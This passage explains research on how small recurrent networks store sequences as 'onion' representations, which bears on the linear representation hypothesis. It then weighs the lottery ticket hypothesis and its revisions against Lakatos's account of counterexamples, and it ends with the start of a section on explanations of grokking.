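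In the repeat task, the network reads between one and nine random symbols from an alphabet of 30, then a marker, and must repeat the symbols in order. As it does so, it receives each symbol it outputs as its next input. Csordás and colleagues trained five networks at each of six sizes. Those with 48 units repeated 95% of new sequences without a mistake, those with 64 units repeated 97%, and the larger ones repeated nearly all of them. The state must already contain the whole sequence when the marker arrives, so the question is how the state stores it.

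### Three hypotheses about the state

The first hypothesis, which the LRH suggests, was that each position in the sequence has its own subspace of the state. To test it, Csordás and colleagues trained a rotation of the state's axes and assigned each rotated axis to at most one position. They could then replace the values on some positions' axes with those from another sequence. Suppose the network has read x, d, y, c. If they swap in the first and third positions from b, q, a, r, the network should output b, d, a, c. This worked almost every time in the largest networks and never in the two smallest sizes.

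The second hypothesis was that the state stores neighbouring pairs, such as "b then d". Pairs suit a network that receives its own output, because after producing b it can look up what follows b. Swapping pairs worked well down to 256 units and about half the time at 128, but it also failed at the two smallest sizes.

Csordás and colleagues arrived at the third hypothesis by inspecting the gates. In a network with 1,024 units, different groups of gates closed abruptly at different positions, which froze a separate part of the state for each symbol. In a network with 64 units, all the gates closed gradually and together, so each symbol entered the state at a smaller scale than the one before. They proposed that the smallest networks encode a symbol's position in the scale at which the symbol is stored. They called this an onion representation because the network recovers the sequence by peeling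 off one layer at a time.

To test the third hypothesis, they learned a vector E for each symbol and a scale s for each position j. To turn symbol A at position j into symbol B, they added the following to the state:

sⱼ(E_B − E_A), with sⱼ = gγʲ + βj + b

They fitted g, γ, β and b separately for each unit. The table gives the percentage of sequences that came out exactly as intended.

| | 48 units | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
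|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 95 | 97 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Swap a subspace for each position | 0 | 0 | 1 | 18 | 91 | 100 |
| Swap a subspace for each pair | 1 | 1 | 54 | 97 | 100 | 100 |
| Onion intervention | 83 | 87 | 89 | 91 | 95 | 94 |

### Decoding an onion by hand

A version with two symbols and two units shows how the code works. Let a be the vector (1, 0) and b the vector (0, 1), and let three positions have scales 1, 0.1 and 0.01. The sequence a, b, a becomes

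1 × (1, 0) + 0.1 × (0, 1) + 0.01 × (1, 0) = (1.01, 0.1)

To decode it, the network outputs the symbol with the larger number and then subtracts that symbol at the current scale.

| Step | State | Larger number | Output | Subtract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1.01, 0.1) | First | a | (1, 0) |
| 2 | (0.01, 0.1) | Second | b | (0, 0.1) |
| 3 | (0.01, 0) | First | a | (0.01, 0) |

The network can do the subtraction because it receives its last output as an input, which identifies the symbol to remove. Each scale must also exceed the sum of all the later ones, or several later copies of one symbol could together outweigh the symbol due next. If each scale is γ times the one before, the later scales add up to less than γ/(1 − γ) times the current one, so the condition holds when γ is below one half. Csordás and colleagues built a simplified model with γ fixed at 0.4 and trained it five times.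 All five trained models repeated every test sequence correctly.

A linear probe can't read most of this code. In the two-symbol version, each digit of the first number stands for a position, with 1 for a and 0 for b. The probe can read the first position by checking whether the number is above 0.5. But the second symbol is a when the number is 0.10, 0.11, 1.10 or 1.11, and b when it is 0.00, 0.01, 1.00 or 1.01. No single cut-off separates these two groups. The second unit does not help, because for every three-symbol sequence its number is 1.11 minus the first.

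### Which version of the hypothesis fails

Yao and colleagues distinguish four versions of the linear representation hypothesis (LRH). The onion representation is a counterexample to the decoding version, because linear probes fail on it. It is consistent with the displacement version, because changing b to a at the second position always adds (0.1, −0.1), whatever the other positions contain. The onion intervention also works by adding a vector in this way.

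The superposition version is harder to judge. An onion state is still a sum of vectors, as that version requires, but the vector for "a in first position" is ten times the vector for "a in second position", so the two share a direction. Scale therefore encodes position, whereas under Olah's definition of linearity it should encode intensity.

A defender could reply by choosing new features. The state (1.01, 0.1) is linear if the features are "how much a" and "how much b", with strengths 1.01 and 0.1. One could even interpret strength as urgency, since the network next outputs the symbol with the greatest strength. This redescription is accurate, but it leaves out which symbol belongs in second place. The network must output that symbol correctly, and no direction in its state reveals which one it is.

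### What the onion intervention can identify

As a control at 64 units, Csordás and colleagues fixed γ and β at 1, and the intervention's accuracy fell from 87% to 21%. With those settings, sⱼ is a constant plus j, so the scale can only change by a constant amount from one position to the next, rather than by a constant ratio. The drop shows that the shape of the scale matters and that a straight line describes it badly.

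The success of the full intervention is harder to interpret, because it also worked on about 95% of sequences in the two largest network sizes, where each position has its own subspace. This can happen because each unit in the formula has its own γ, so a symbol's vector can change direction as well as length between positions. If γ is 0.1 for one unit and 0.5 for another, a symbol that starts as (1, 1) becomes (0.1, 0.5) at the next position and (0.01, 0.25) at the one after. With enough units that have different values of γ, a linear map can separate the positions completely. The formula therefore covers both a pure onion, in which all units fade at the same rate, and an approximation to a linear code.

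Csordás and colleagues report a more informative comparison in their appendix, with networks they trained without feedback. These networks received a blank input at each output step, so they had no copy of their last output to subtract. The table compares the two kinds of network at 64 units, again by percentage of sequences.

| Test | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Swap a subspace for each position | 0 | 37 |
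| Swap a subspace for each pair | 1 | 95 |
| Linear probe | 1 | 89 |
| Non-linear probe that reads all positions at once | 4 | 95 |
| Onion intervention | 87 | 41 |
| Onion probe, which peels off layers | 97 | 96 |

The linear tools work on 64-unit networks without feedback, so a shortage of units does not explain why they fail on the networks with feedback. The onion intervention does worse on the networks without feedback, as it should if those networks use a linear code. The onion probe does equally well on both kinds of network, so its success is almost no evidence about which code a network uses.

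At 128 units, the intervention also discriminates less well. It reached 76% on networks without feedback, even though swapping a subspace for each position worked every time in those networks. The case for the onion therefore depends on the failure of the linear tools and on the gates that close in step at least as much as on the 87%.

### Maps that fit too much

Researchers who allow non-linear representations also have to restrict them. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) studied interventions that re-express a network's activations with a reversible map and then swap part of the result. It proved that if the map can be any reversible function, one can match any algorithm for a task to any network that performs the task. The proof also assumes, among other things, that every layer preserves all the information about the input.

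Their experiments went further than the theorem. They gave language models sentences in which one of two people gives something to the other, and the models had to name the recipient. When the map was a flexible neural network, swaps succeeded 100% of the time even in models with random, untrained weights. The map was evidently computing something that the model could not. Accuracy was low when the test sentences contained names that were absent from the map's training data.

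The onion intervention is far more restricted than this. With 64 units and 30 symbols, it has 34 × 64 = 2,176 adjustable numbers, close to the 2,016 needed to specify a rotation in 64 dimensions. It also fails on most sequences in small networks without feedback, whereas an all-purpose map would not.

The onion formula could still face a harder test. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, accept the theorem but argue that a good explanation should also predict what a network does in new circumstances. (Geiger also co-wrote the onion paper.) One could test the onion formula this way by fitting it to the first six positions and checking whether the curve predicts the scales of the last three.

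Linear maps can mislead as well. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine a language model with an added unit that registers whether a sentence's subject is male or female but affects nothing else. A linear map can combine this unit with the direction that controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. Swapping the combined feature then makes the subject's gender appear to control the verb, although it does not. The researchers found similar false features in real models, on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition.

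By the same reasoning, the high scores of the linear swaps in the largest GRUs do not prove on their own that those networks store positions linearly. But other evidence supports that conclusion, since linear probes recovered 97% to 99% of sequences and the gates closed separately for each position.

### What produces an onion

Whether the result carries over to other networks depends on what causes it. Csordás and colleagues suggest that the small networks learn onions because they have too few units for a linear code. A linear code needs a distinguishable direction for each of the 270 combinations of 30 symbols and nine positions (they give the figure as 300), while an onion needs only 30 directions. The results at different sizes fit this explanation. The networks with 64 units have about four combinations per unit and learn onions, while those with 512 have more units than combinations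 and give each position its own subspace.

But a shortage of room can't be the whole cause. Networks with 64 units and no feedback learned a linear code and still repeated almost every sequence. Networks without feedback did poorly only at 48 units. It seems that feedback makes an onion possible and that a shortage of room leads training to favour it.

Csordás and colleagues concede that an onion representation suits recall in the original or reverse order but can't serve as a general store from which a network retrieves any item at any time. Numerical precision also limits it, because each layer is smaller in magnitude than the last. Their networks still worked with 16-bit numbers, perhaps because many units carry the same layers, but nobody knows how much an onion representation can hold.

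Philosophers of biology have examined the same kind of inference, from laboratory animals to people. Daniel Steel explains that it risks being circular, because to know that a rat is a good model for some effect in people, one seems to need to know already how the effect works in people, which would make the rat unnecessary. He proposes learning the mechanism in the animal and then comparing the two species only at the stages where they are most likely to differ. The table makes that comparison for the onion.

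| Condition | Small GRUs on the repeat task | Transformer language models |
|---|---|---|
| One state must hold everything | Yes | No, because attention can look back at earlier text |
| The network receives its own output | Yes | Yes, when generating text |
| It needs the items in a fixed order | Yes | Only for some tasks, such as reciting a list |
| There are more items than units | Yes, about four combinations per unit | Probably, but few features are active at once |

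The paper's case for transfer concerns the last row. It notes that language models handle an enormous number of features in a comparatively small activation space, so they may be under similar pressure to compress. But if features are rarely active together, a network can also compress them through superposition, which still gives each feature a direction.

The first row is the bigger obstacle. A transformer can repeat a list without compressing it into one state. State-space models, a newer family that uses recurrence instead of attention, must compress the list, and Csordás and colleagues chose GRUs partly with those models in mind. They have reason to think that onions could form in both state-space models and transformers, but they tested neither.

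The result may not even apply to most recurrent networks. In *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, Zhang and McCoy (2026) trained GRUs and two other kinds of recurrent network, all with 256 units, to copy or reverse sequences of six symbols drawn from 20. They modelled each state as a sum over the symbols, combining a vector for each symbol with a vector for its position. When they replaced the real states with the modelled ones, the networks still gave the right output 99.97% of the time.

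A linear map can recover every symbol from such a sum if the position vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. In a pure onion, the position vectors reduce to single numbers such as 1, 0.1 and 0.01, which are multiples of one another, so they are not independent. But Zhang and McCoy used networks with twice as many units as combinations, so the explanation that onions arise from a shortage of room would not predict them there.

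A better test would increase the number of units and combinations together. A GRU with 512 units would need about 2,200 combinations to match the ratio in the 64-unit networks. If it then learned an onion, the paper's argument about large models would be much stronger, because the effect would depend on crowding and not on small size.

### Non-linear representations in large models

Researchers disagree about whether large language models contain non-linear representations. Geiger and colleagues write that there is "no known example" of a pretrained large language model that uses one for a variable in its computation, but Lee and colleagues list several counterexamples to the strong LRH in such models. GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3 8B represent the numbers used in two-digit addition on a spiral, and Llama 3 70B represents the elements of the periodic table on one.

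Much of this conflict comes from different uses of "linear". A spiral combines movement along an axis with movement around a circle. Like the circles for days and months, it can lie in a flat subspace. If it does, it is evidence against the claim that features are one-dimensional, but not against the decoding version of linearity. None of the language models on the list has an onion representation.

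Two studies report a different kind of failure. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) examines how a language model represents its estimate of a distribution over numbers. As the distribution's centre moves from 300 to 700, the activations trace a curve. Steering the model in a straight line between two points on the curve pushed its predictions far from the intended distributions, while steering along the curve kept them much closer. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) reports the same contrast for reasoning tasks with cyclic and sequential structure.

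These results are evidence against the displacement version, which the onion does not contradict. Adding a fixed vector works in the small GRUs, where linear probes fail, but gives unnatural results in these language models, where a linear probe might still read the value. The newer findings therefore support the general suspicion that not everything is linear, but they don't show that onions occur in large models.

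Linearity in large models may also be a matter of degree. In one example from *How are linear representations learned?* (2026), a measure of alignment between related concept vectors rose and fell during training and levelled off well below its maximum. Removing non-linear steps from the language model Gemma 4 and the image model DINOv3 made linear probes generalise better. Zhang and McCoy's sums explained over 60% of the variation in the activations of three language models reading simple sentences. The rest may or may not be non-linear structure.

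### A condition for linear structure

In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) measured the link between linear structure and word co-occurrence. They studied about two dozen factual relations, such as country and capital, in three language models with public training data. For each relation, they fitted a single linear map from the model's internal vector for the subject to its vector for the answer. They then used the map to edit the subject's vector and counted how often the model gave the intended answer.

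This success rate correlated at 0.82 with how often the subject and the answer occur together in the training data. It correlated less with the frequency of the subject alone (0.66) or the answer alone (0.59). On average, edits succeeded more than 90% of the time for relations whose pairs occurred together at least about 1,000 times for OLMo-7B, 2,000 times for GPT-J and 4,000 times for the smaller OLMo-1B. Whether a relation reached the threshold early or late in training made little difference.

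One exception was the relation between stars and their constellations. OLMo-7B named the right constellation for 84% of stars, but edits based on the linear map succeeded only 44% of the time. A star and its constellation occur together only about 21 times on average in the training data. The model therefore recalls many facts that no single linear map captures. Merullo and colleagues leave open how it does so, and cite the onion as a reason to look for non-linear methods. But a failed linear map is weak evidence that the model uses a non-linear method, because it might use different linear maps for different stars.

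The finding is a correlation, and retraining a model with some pairs made rarer or more common would test whether frequency is the cause. It is still easier to extrapolate than the onion result, because researchers can check whether a new model's training data meets the frequency condition before they look inside the model. The onion result has no comparable threshold, such as a number of combinations per unit above which onions form.

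### Claims that are about toy models

No extrapolation is needed when the claim itself is about toy models. Elhage and colleagues wrote that superposition "doesn't occur in linear models", which lack a non-linear step such as ReLU. In *Alternative Models of Superposition*, Roe and Goldstein trained a model without a ReLU to represent 100 features in two dimensions. Each training example had one target feature, and any others present were at most a tenth of the target's maximum strength. The training penalised errors only in the target's output. In one run, 31 of the 100 features produced the highest output at their own position when active alone. With sparser inputs, more than 50 did.

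This model refutes the claim if the claim covers every linear model, but not if it covers only models trained to reconstruct all their features. Commenters replied that Elhage and colleagues had made the narrower claim, and that ignoring 99 outputs makes the task far easier. Roe and Goldstein accept that their setting is different and that selecting a single output to score may act as a hidden non-linearity. They spent roughly 30 hours on the work and say they are not confident in the findings.

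## Judge whether the lottery ticket hypothesis was narrowed legitimately

The onion representation raised doubt about whether a result from small networks carries over to large ones. The lottery ticket hypothesis (LTH) raises the same doubt, but here researchers found the supporting evidence in small networks and the problems in larger ones. The hypothesis's proposers then changed the claim. Such a change may improve a claim or only make it harder to refute, and the philosopher Imre Lakatos proposed a test for telling the two apart.

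### The claim and the search procedure

Frankle and Carbin stated in symbols what it takes for a sparse subnetwork to be a winning ticket, that is, to match the full network when trained alone. Let θ₀ be the initial weights. Suppose that the full network reaches its lowest error on held-out data at step j, with test accuracy a. A mask m is a list of ones and zeros, and m ⊙ θ₀ keeps the initial weights marked 1 and sets the rest to zero. Suppose that the masked network reaches its own lowest error at step j′, with accuracy a′. The claim is that

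there is a mask m with j′ ≤ j, a′ ≥ a and ‖m‖₀ ≪ |θ|

where ‖m‖₀ is the number of weights kept and |θ| is the total number.

They searched for such a mask by repeatedly training the network, deleting the smallest weights and resetting the rest to θ₀, a method now known as iterative magnitude pruning. Each round typically deletes 20% of the remaining weights, so seven rounds leave about 21% and fifteen leave about 3.5%. On LeNet, a small network that classifies handwritten digits, the subnetwork with 21% of the weights reached its lowest error 38% sooner than the full network. Accuracy fell below the full network's only when about 3% of the weights remained. When Frankle and Carbin gave the same subnetworks new random weights, accuracy began to fall when 21% of the weights remained.

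The original lottery ticket paper also reported the first problems with the hypothesis. These appeared in two deeper networks, VGG-19 and a small ResNet, trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images in ten classes. At the usual learning rate of 0.1, which sets the size of each training step, neither network yielded winning tickets. At 0.01, the best ResNet tickets reached 89.5% accuracy, but the full network reached 90.5% at 0.1. Warm-up, which starts with tiny steps and gradually enlarges them, produced winning tickets in VGG-19 at a rate of 0.1. In the ResNet, it produced them at 0.03 but never at 0.1.

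### Failures on larger networks

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Rethinking the Value of Network Pruning*, tested whether the original initial weights matter. They trained VGG-16 and ResNet-50, two large image classifiers, on CIFAR-10 and then pruned them. They retrained each subnetwork from either its original initial weights or new random ones. The table gives the average accuracy over five runs after they removed 80% of the weights in a single step.

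| Network | Learning rate | Full network | Original initial weights | New random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.1 | 93.76 | 93.74 | 93.72 |
| VGG-16 | 0.01 | 92.69 | 92.75 | 92.07 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.1 | 93.48 | 91.83 | 91.69 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.01 | 91.06 | 90.92 | 89.71 |

The original weights helped only at the low learning rate, which gave worse networks overall. The ResNet-50 ticket at the low rate (90.92%) did worse than a randomly reinitialised subnetwork at the high rate (91.69%).

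The VGG-16 result at the high learning rate is a different kind of failure from the ResNet-50 one. The VGG-16 subnetwork matched the full network's accuracy, so it satisfies the claim in symbols. But the subnetwork did just as well when restarted from random weights, so its original initial weights gave it no advantage. The claim in symbols omits this comparison, although the name "winning ticket" depends on it. Frankle and Carbin replied that a network with many more weights than it needs can be moderately pruned and still train well from any starting point, and that initial weights matter only beyond this. With warm-up, they found winning tickets in VGG-19 after removing up to 98.5% of its weights, and these did much worse when reinitialised.

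Gale, Elsen and Hooker (2019), in *The State of Sparsity in Deep Neural Networks*, ran the lottery ticket experiment on a larger scale, using a transformer for translation and ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They removed between 50% and 98% of the weights, reset the rest to their initial values and retrained. At each level of sparsity, they used three masks for ResNet-50 and five for the transformer, and trained several copies with each mask.

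None of these subnetworks matched an ordinary pruned network, which keeps its trained weights instead of restarting from initial ones. Gale and colleagues removed 80% of ResNet-50's weights with a better-tuned version of ordinary pruning and still reached 76.52% accuracy, against 76.69% for the full network, so the subnetworks did not fall short because ResNet-50 needs all its weights. They called their results "strong counterexamples" and thought the likely cause was the scale of the models and the difficulty of the tasks. They conceded that they could not rule out success under settings they had not tried.

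### What a failed search leaves open

A failed search cannot show that no suitable mask exists, so Gale and colleagues' result instead counts against the claim that iterative magnitude pruning finds one.

The wording of the hypothesis has also varied. Frankle and Carbin wrote of "a" dense network, which could be read as strict or generic. In a follow-up paper, Frankle and other colleagues wrote of "typical" networks, and later papers wrote of "every" and "any" network. Gale and colleagues' two networks are weak evidence against the generic version and do not refute the strict one.

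*Proving the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Malach and colleagues, 2020) proved a stronger existence claim, that a large enough random network contains a subnetwork that approximates any given target network without training. Roughly, among enough random weights, some will be close to the ones required, and the mask keeps those. The original proof needed a random network whose size is polynomial in the target's. According to *LotteryCodec* (2025), later proofs reduced the extra size needed to a logarithmic factor and extended the result to convolutional networks, the usual design for images.

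This is called the strong lottery ticket hypothesis, but it does not settle the original one. The random network must be larger than its target, so the theorem does not show that a random ResNet-50 contains a subnetwork as good as a trained ResNet-50, unless some much smaller network could perform equally well. Frankle and Carbin also asked why some sparse networks learn well from their initial weights, and a theorem about untrained subnetworks does not explain that. The proof does not make the mask easy to find, either.

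### Resetting to a point early in training

Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, changed one step of the procedure. Instead of resetting the surviving weights to their initial values, they rewound them to their values after k steps of training. They revised the hypothesis to match. If the full network has initial weights W₀, has weights Wₖ after k steps, and reaches accuracy a* in T* steps, then

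there are a step k ≪ T* and a mask m with ‖m‖₁ ≪ |W₀| such that m ⊙ Wₖ reaches accuracy a ≥ a* in at most T* − k further steps

Rewinding worked on ImageNet. The image classifiers ResNet-50 and Inception-v3 lost no accuracy when 70% of their weights were removed and the rest were rewound to their values from 4.4% and 3.5% of the way through training, respectively. For SqueezeNet, a smaller network, 50% of the weights were removed and the rest were rewound to 6.6%.

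Taken alone, the revision weakens the hypothesis. Any network that satisfies the original claim also satisfies the revised one, with k = 0, but the reverse is not true, so the revised claim rules out less. It also requires k to be much less than T* (k ≪ T*), which sets no exact limit on k. If k could be as large as T*, the claim would be close to what researchers already knew, that one can prune a fully trained network and restore its accuracy with a little more training.

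### The stability test

A year later, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, proposed a condition for when the procedure works. Training is partly random, because the network sees its examples in a random order and often with random alterations. They call a network stable if this randomness does not affect where training ends up. They test it as follows:

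1. Take the network's weights after k steps of training, and make two copies.
2. Train both copies to the end, each with a different random order and different random alterations.
3. Blend the two sets of final weights, W₁ and W₂, in 30 different proportions, and measure the error E of each blend.
4. Subtract the average error of the two copies from the highest error among the blends.

instability = max E(αW₁ + (1 − α)W₂) − ½(E(W₁) + E(W₂)), for α from 0 to 1

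If both copies get 8% of images wrong and the worst blend gets 60% wrong, the instability is 52 percentage points. A value below 2 percentage points counts as stable. If error is pictured as height in a landscape, low instability means that the two copies lie in the same valley, with no ridge between them.

LeNet was the only full network that was stable from its initial weights. For the others, the worst blends were no better than random guessing. But they all became stable early in training, ResNet-20 after 3% and ResNet-50 after 20%. Copies that start later also have less time to drift apart. Frankle and colleagues therefore repeated the test on two networks, training the copies for the full length from every starting point, and got the same results.

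They then tested heavily pruned subnetworks. (ResNet-20 is the network that Frankle and Carbin had mistakenly called ResNet-18.)

| Network and training | Accuracy lost after resetting to the initial weights (points) | Stable from the initial weights? | Share of training after which the subnetwork is stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 0.1 | Yes | 0% |
| ResNet-20, standard | 3.2 | No | 0.8% |
| ResNet-20, low learning rate | −0.2 | Yes | 0% |
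| ResNet-20, warm-up | 0.1 | Yes | 0% |
| VGG-16, standard | 2.8 | No | 1.6% |
| VGG-16, low learning rate | 0.1 | Yes | 0% |
| VGG-16, warm-up | 0.2 | Yes | 0% |
| ResNet-50 | 2.4 | No | 5.5% |
| Inception-v3 | 2.4 | No | 3.5% |

All five successes had stable subnetworks, and none of the four failures did. In the failures, rewinding restored full accuracy at about the point where the subnetwork became stable.

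Stability and accuracy do not match perfectly at other levels of pruning, which Frankle and colleagues measured for ResNet-20 and VGG-16. In ResNet-20, the two coincided only when 13% to 51% of the weights remained. With fewer weights, subnetworks could be stable and still fall short of the full network's accuracy. Stability is unnecessary when nearly all the weights remain, since the unpruned ResNet-20 is unstable but trivially matches its own accuracy. The stability condition therefore applies to a middle range of sizes, which researchers have to find by experiment.

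### Lakatos on responses to counterexamples

Lakatos (1963), in *Proofs and Refutations (I)*, named the ways mathematicians respond to counterexamples. Olah appealed to Lakatos when clarifying the linear representation hypothesis. Lakatos's main case is Euler's conjecture that for any polyhedron, a solid with flat faces, the number of corners minus the number of edges plus the number of faces is 2. A cube has 8 corners, 12 edges and 6 faces, and 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) describes the first counterexample, a cube with a smaller cube hollowed out of its middle. It has twice as many corners, edges and faces as an ordinary cube, so the total is 4.

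- **Monster-barring** excludes the awkward case by definition. The hollow cube, a defender says, isn't really a polyhedron.
- **Strategic withdrawal** retreats to a domain that seems safe, such as polyhedra with no hollows or dents.
- **Lemma-incorporation** finds the hidden assumption that the counterexample violates and adds it to the claim. The proof of Euler's conjecture involves removing one face and stretching the rest of the surface flat. This is impossible for the hollow cube, whose surface is in two separate pieces, so the improved theorem covers only solids that can be flattened in this way.

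For the LTH, monster-barring would mean saying that any network without a winning ticket must have been badly trained. Strategic withdrawal would mean claiming only that small image classifiers contain winning tickets, which is true as far as anyone knows but doesn't explain why size should matter. The stability condition is closest to lemma-incorporation. The original procedure assumes that a subnetwork reset to its initial weights will again reach a good solution, and the stability test checks whether random noise can lead it to a different solution.

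In *Proofs and Refutations*, a proof reveals the hidden assumption. Frankle and colleagues had only a correlation, so they needed another way to show that they had found the right condition. Lakatos (1970) gives one for the empirical sciences in *Science as Successful Prediction*. A revised theory must make new predictions, meaning ones that the old theory made improbable or ruled out, and some of them must come true. Lakatos calls a revision "content-decreasing" if it only reinterprets the words to remove the contradiction. His example of success is Halley's comet, which returned when and where Halley had calculated from Newton's theory.

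### Did the stability condition predict anything new?

Sorting the known successes and failures counts for little under this test, because Frankle and colleagues knew most of them when they proposed the condition. They had also changed their measure of stability, which in 2019 was the distance between the two copies' final weights. By that earlier measure, the VGG-19 subnetwork trained at a low learning rate was 2.5 times as stable as a random one, yet its accuracy was still a point below the full network's.

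Another group, Maene, Li and Moens (2021), provided better evidence in *Towards Understanding Iterative Magnitude Pruning*. They reasoned that if instability is the obstacle, any method of stabilising training should remove it. Each training step uses a small random batch of examples, and a larger batch makes the step less random. So Frankle and Carbin's original procedure should work without rewinding if the batches are large enough.

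The narrowed hypothesis correctly predicted that larger batches would help. On ResNet-20 with the usual batches of 128 images, tickets reset to their initial weights did no better than reinitialised ones. With much larger batches they did better, and the measured instability fell as these winning tickets appeared. The change came at around 512 images per batch, where adding warm-up helped. Maene and colleagues report similar results for ResNet-50. The original hypothesis gives no reason to expect batch size to matter, so this is a new prediction in Lakatos's sense. It was less risky than Halley's prediction of his comet's return, because Frankle and Carbin already knew that low learning rates and warm-up helped, and both also stabilise early training.

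Maene and colleagues went further and suggested that winning tickets exist in all networks, so a failed search means only that training was unstable. On its own, this would be monster-barring, because it explains away any failure. It is acceptable only because researchers can measure stability separately. A heavily pruned subnetwork in the middle range that was stable but still fell short of the full network's accuracy would count against the stability condition.

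Their result also does not show that Gale and colleagues overlooked a ticket. Frankle and Carbin's notation compares a subnetwork and a full network trained in the same way, so whether a ticket exists depends on the training method. A mask that works with large batches may not work with small ones. One could test this by finding a mask with large batches and retraining the masked network with small ones.

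### Did a different claim take the name?

The strongest evidence that the original claim failed comes from the people who proposed it. In 2020, Frankle and colleagues began calling rewound subnetworks "matching" rather than "winning tickets", because partly trained weights are no longer random and so cannot have won an initialisation lottery. They also wrote that in more challenging settings there was "no empirical evidence" for the hypothesis as first stated.

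Giving up the random start also loses some of the hypothesis's practical promise. Frankle and Carbin had hoped that people could train small networks from the beginning and save most of the computation. Rewinding requires training the full network for the first few per cent of the steps, and finding the mask still requires training it to the end at least once.

In *Sanity Checks for Lottery Tickets*, Ma, Yuan and colleagues (2021) treat rewinding as a separate subject and argue that some of the early tickets outperformed weak baselines. They trained ResNet-20 at a learning rate of 0.005 for about 78 epochs, as Frankle and Carbin had, and then for 160.

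| Passes through the data | Full network | Original initial weights | New random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 78 | 88.0 | 87.1 | 80.3 |
| 160 | 89.6 | 87.4 | 82.9 |

More training helped the full network more than the ticket, and a learning rate of 0.1 raised the full network's accuracy to 92.3%. Ma and colleagues therefore require a ticket to match the full network's best accuracy and to beat both a reinitialised subnetwork and a small dense network of the same size. None of the methods they tried produced a ticket that met all their conditions.

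The first requirement is fair, since matching a half-trained network means little. But Ma and colleagues also made the claim stricter than Frankle and Carbin's formal statement, so failing their test does not refute that statement. They count accuracy on CIFAR-10 as "similar" only if it is within half a point, so even the ticket in the first row of the table fails, although they describe it as close to the full network.

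Maene and colleagues' other experiments undermine the idea of a lottery more directly. They tested Evci and colleagues' suggestion that a ticket succeeds by relearning the solution of the network it was pruned from. When they added a penalty that pushed each round of training away from all earlier solutions, the tickets did no better than reinitialised subnetworks. The penalty had no noticeable effect on the reinitialised subnetworks, so it did not simply make training harder. When they reversed the penalty to pull the network towards earlier solutions, tickets appeared even in unstable training, though they were weaker than those produced by rewinding.

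If this is right, the initial weights work because training can return from them to a solution the full network has already reached, not because they are lucky in themselves, and the mask carries information about that solution. This explains why stability matters, since a noisy run may not return to it. It also suggests that nobody could have identified these tickets without first training the full network.

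So the repair passes Lakatos's test, even though the original claim failed. These verdicts are compatible because Lakatos considers a theory falsified only when a better one replaces it. The better theory must explain the old one's successes and predict new facts, some of which must be confirmed. The stability account explains why LeNet worked and predicted the effect of large batches, so by his definition it falsifies the simple claim that the procedure finds winning tickets at initialisation. Counting the stability account's successes as support for that earlier claim would be illegitimate.

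| Claim | Where it stands | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Every dense network contains a winning ticket | Unrefuted, and proved in a related form for very large random networks | A proof that no mask works for some network |
| The procedure finds a ticket at initialisation | True of small networks, false of larger ones with standard training | More failures like those of Gale and colleagues |
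| The procedure finds a matching subnetwork early in training | True of the ImageNet networks tested | A network that needs rewinding to a late stage |
| Within a middle range of sizes, the procedure succeeds when the subnetwork is stable | Supported, including by a new prediction | A stable subnetwork in that range that falls short |
| Tickets succeed because of lucky initial weights | Doubtful | Tickets that fail when kept away from earlier solutions, as Maene and colleagues found |

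### The hypothesis in 2025 and 2026

Recent summaries tend to merge these claims. Liu, Zhang and colleagues wrote in *A Survey of Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2024) that many works have proved the hypothesis "both empirically and theoretically". *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) likewise concludes that it holds broadly, and cites Malach and colleagues among its evidence. These verdicts are reasonable for the existence claim but don't follow for the claim that training from random initial weights works in large networks, which the proofs do not address.

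*Not All Explanations* is less positive about the hypothesis's usefulness. Researchers have made little progress on finding tickets before training despite much effort, and the approach has not become practical. The paper quotes Frankle as saying "I really don't think people should be working on lottery tickets".

In *Bayesian Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Kuhn, Weyrauch and colleagues (2026) extended the lottery ticket experiments to networks whose weights are probability distributions instead of single numbers. They advise pruning mainly by a weight's size and only secondarily by its uncertainty.

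Bebchuk and Shavit (2026), in *Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space*, used toy models to study what a winning ticket preserves. Each feature in their networks has a recognisable code, and they can measure how far the network is from that code at any point in training. They found that winning tickets correspond to places that, at initialisation, are already close to the final codes and have little interference between features. Methods that searched for such places often found better tickets than methods based on weights.

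This gives the initial state a larger role than Maene and colleagues' account does, although that role depends on the state's arrangement of features rather than a particular set of weights. Frankle and Carbin considered a similar idea, that a ticket's weights start close to their final values, and rejected it because those weights moved further in training than the others did. Both findings can be true, since weights can change a great deal while the features they encode stay near where they began.

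## Test explanations of grokking against counterexamples

Researchers have proposed at least half a dozen explanations of grokking, and for several of them, they have also found a model that groks without the supposed cause. Such a model shows only that the cause is not necessary for grokking.

### The original finding

Power and colleagues trained a transformer on half of the division table modulo 97. It showed almost no sign of learning the other half until about step 100,000. Its loss on that half, which penalises confident mistakes, started rising at about step 100 and began to fall only near step 100,000.

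The delay before networks generalise depends heavily on the amount of data. Power and colleagues trained networks to multiply permutations of five items. When they trained on 25–30% of the multiplication table, removing a further 1% raised the median time to generalise by 40–50%. With much more data, accuracy on seen and unseen examples rose at nearly the same time.

Weight decay more than halved the data that networks needed to generalise, compared with most other changes to training, so it was an obvious candidate for the cause of grokking. But Power and colleagues mention in an appendix that they trained the division network without weight decay, to emphasise how late generalisation can begin. That network is the best-known example of grokking, so there was a counterexample to the claim that grokking requires weight decay before anyone had proposed weight decay as the explanation.

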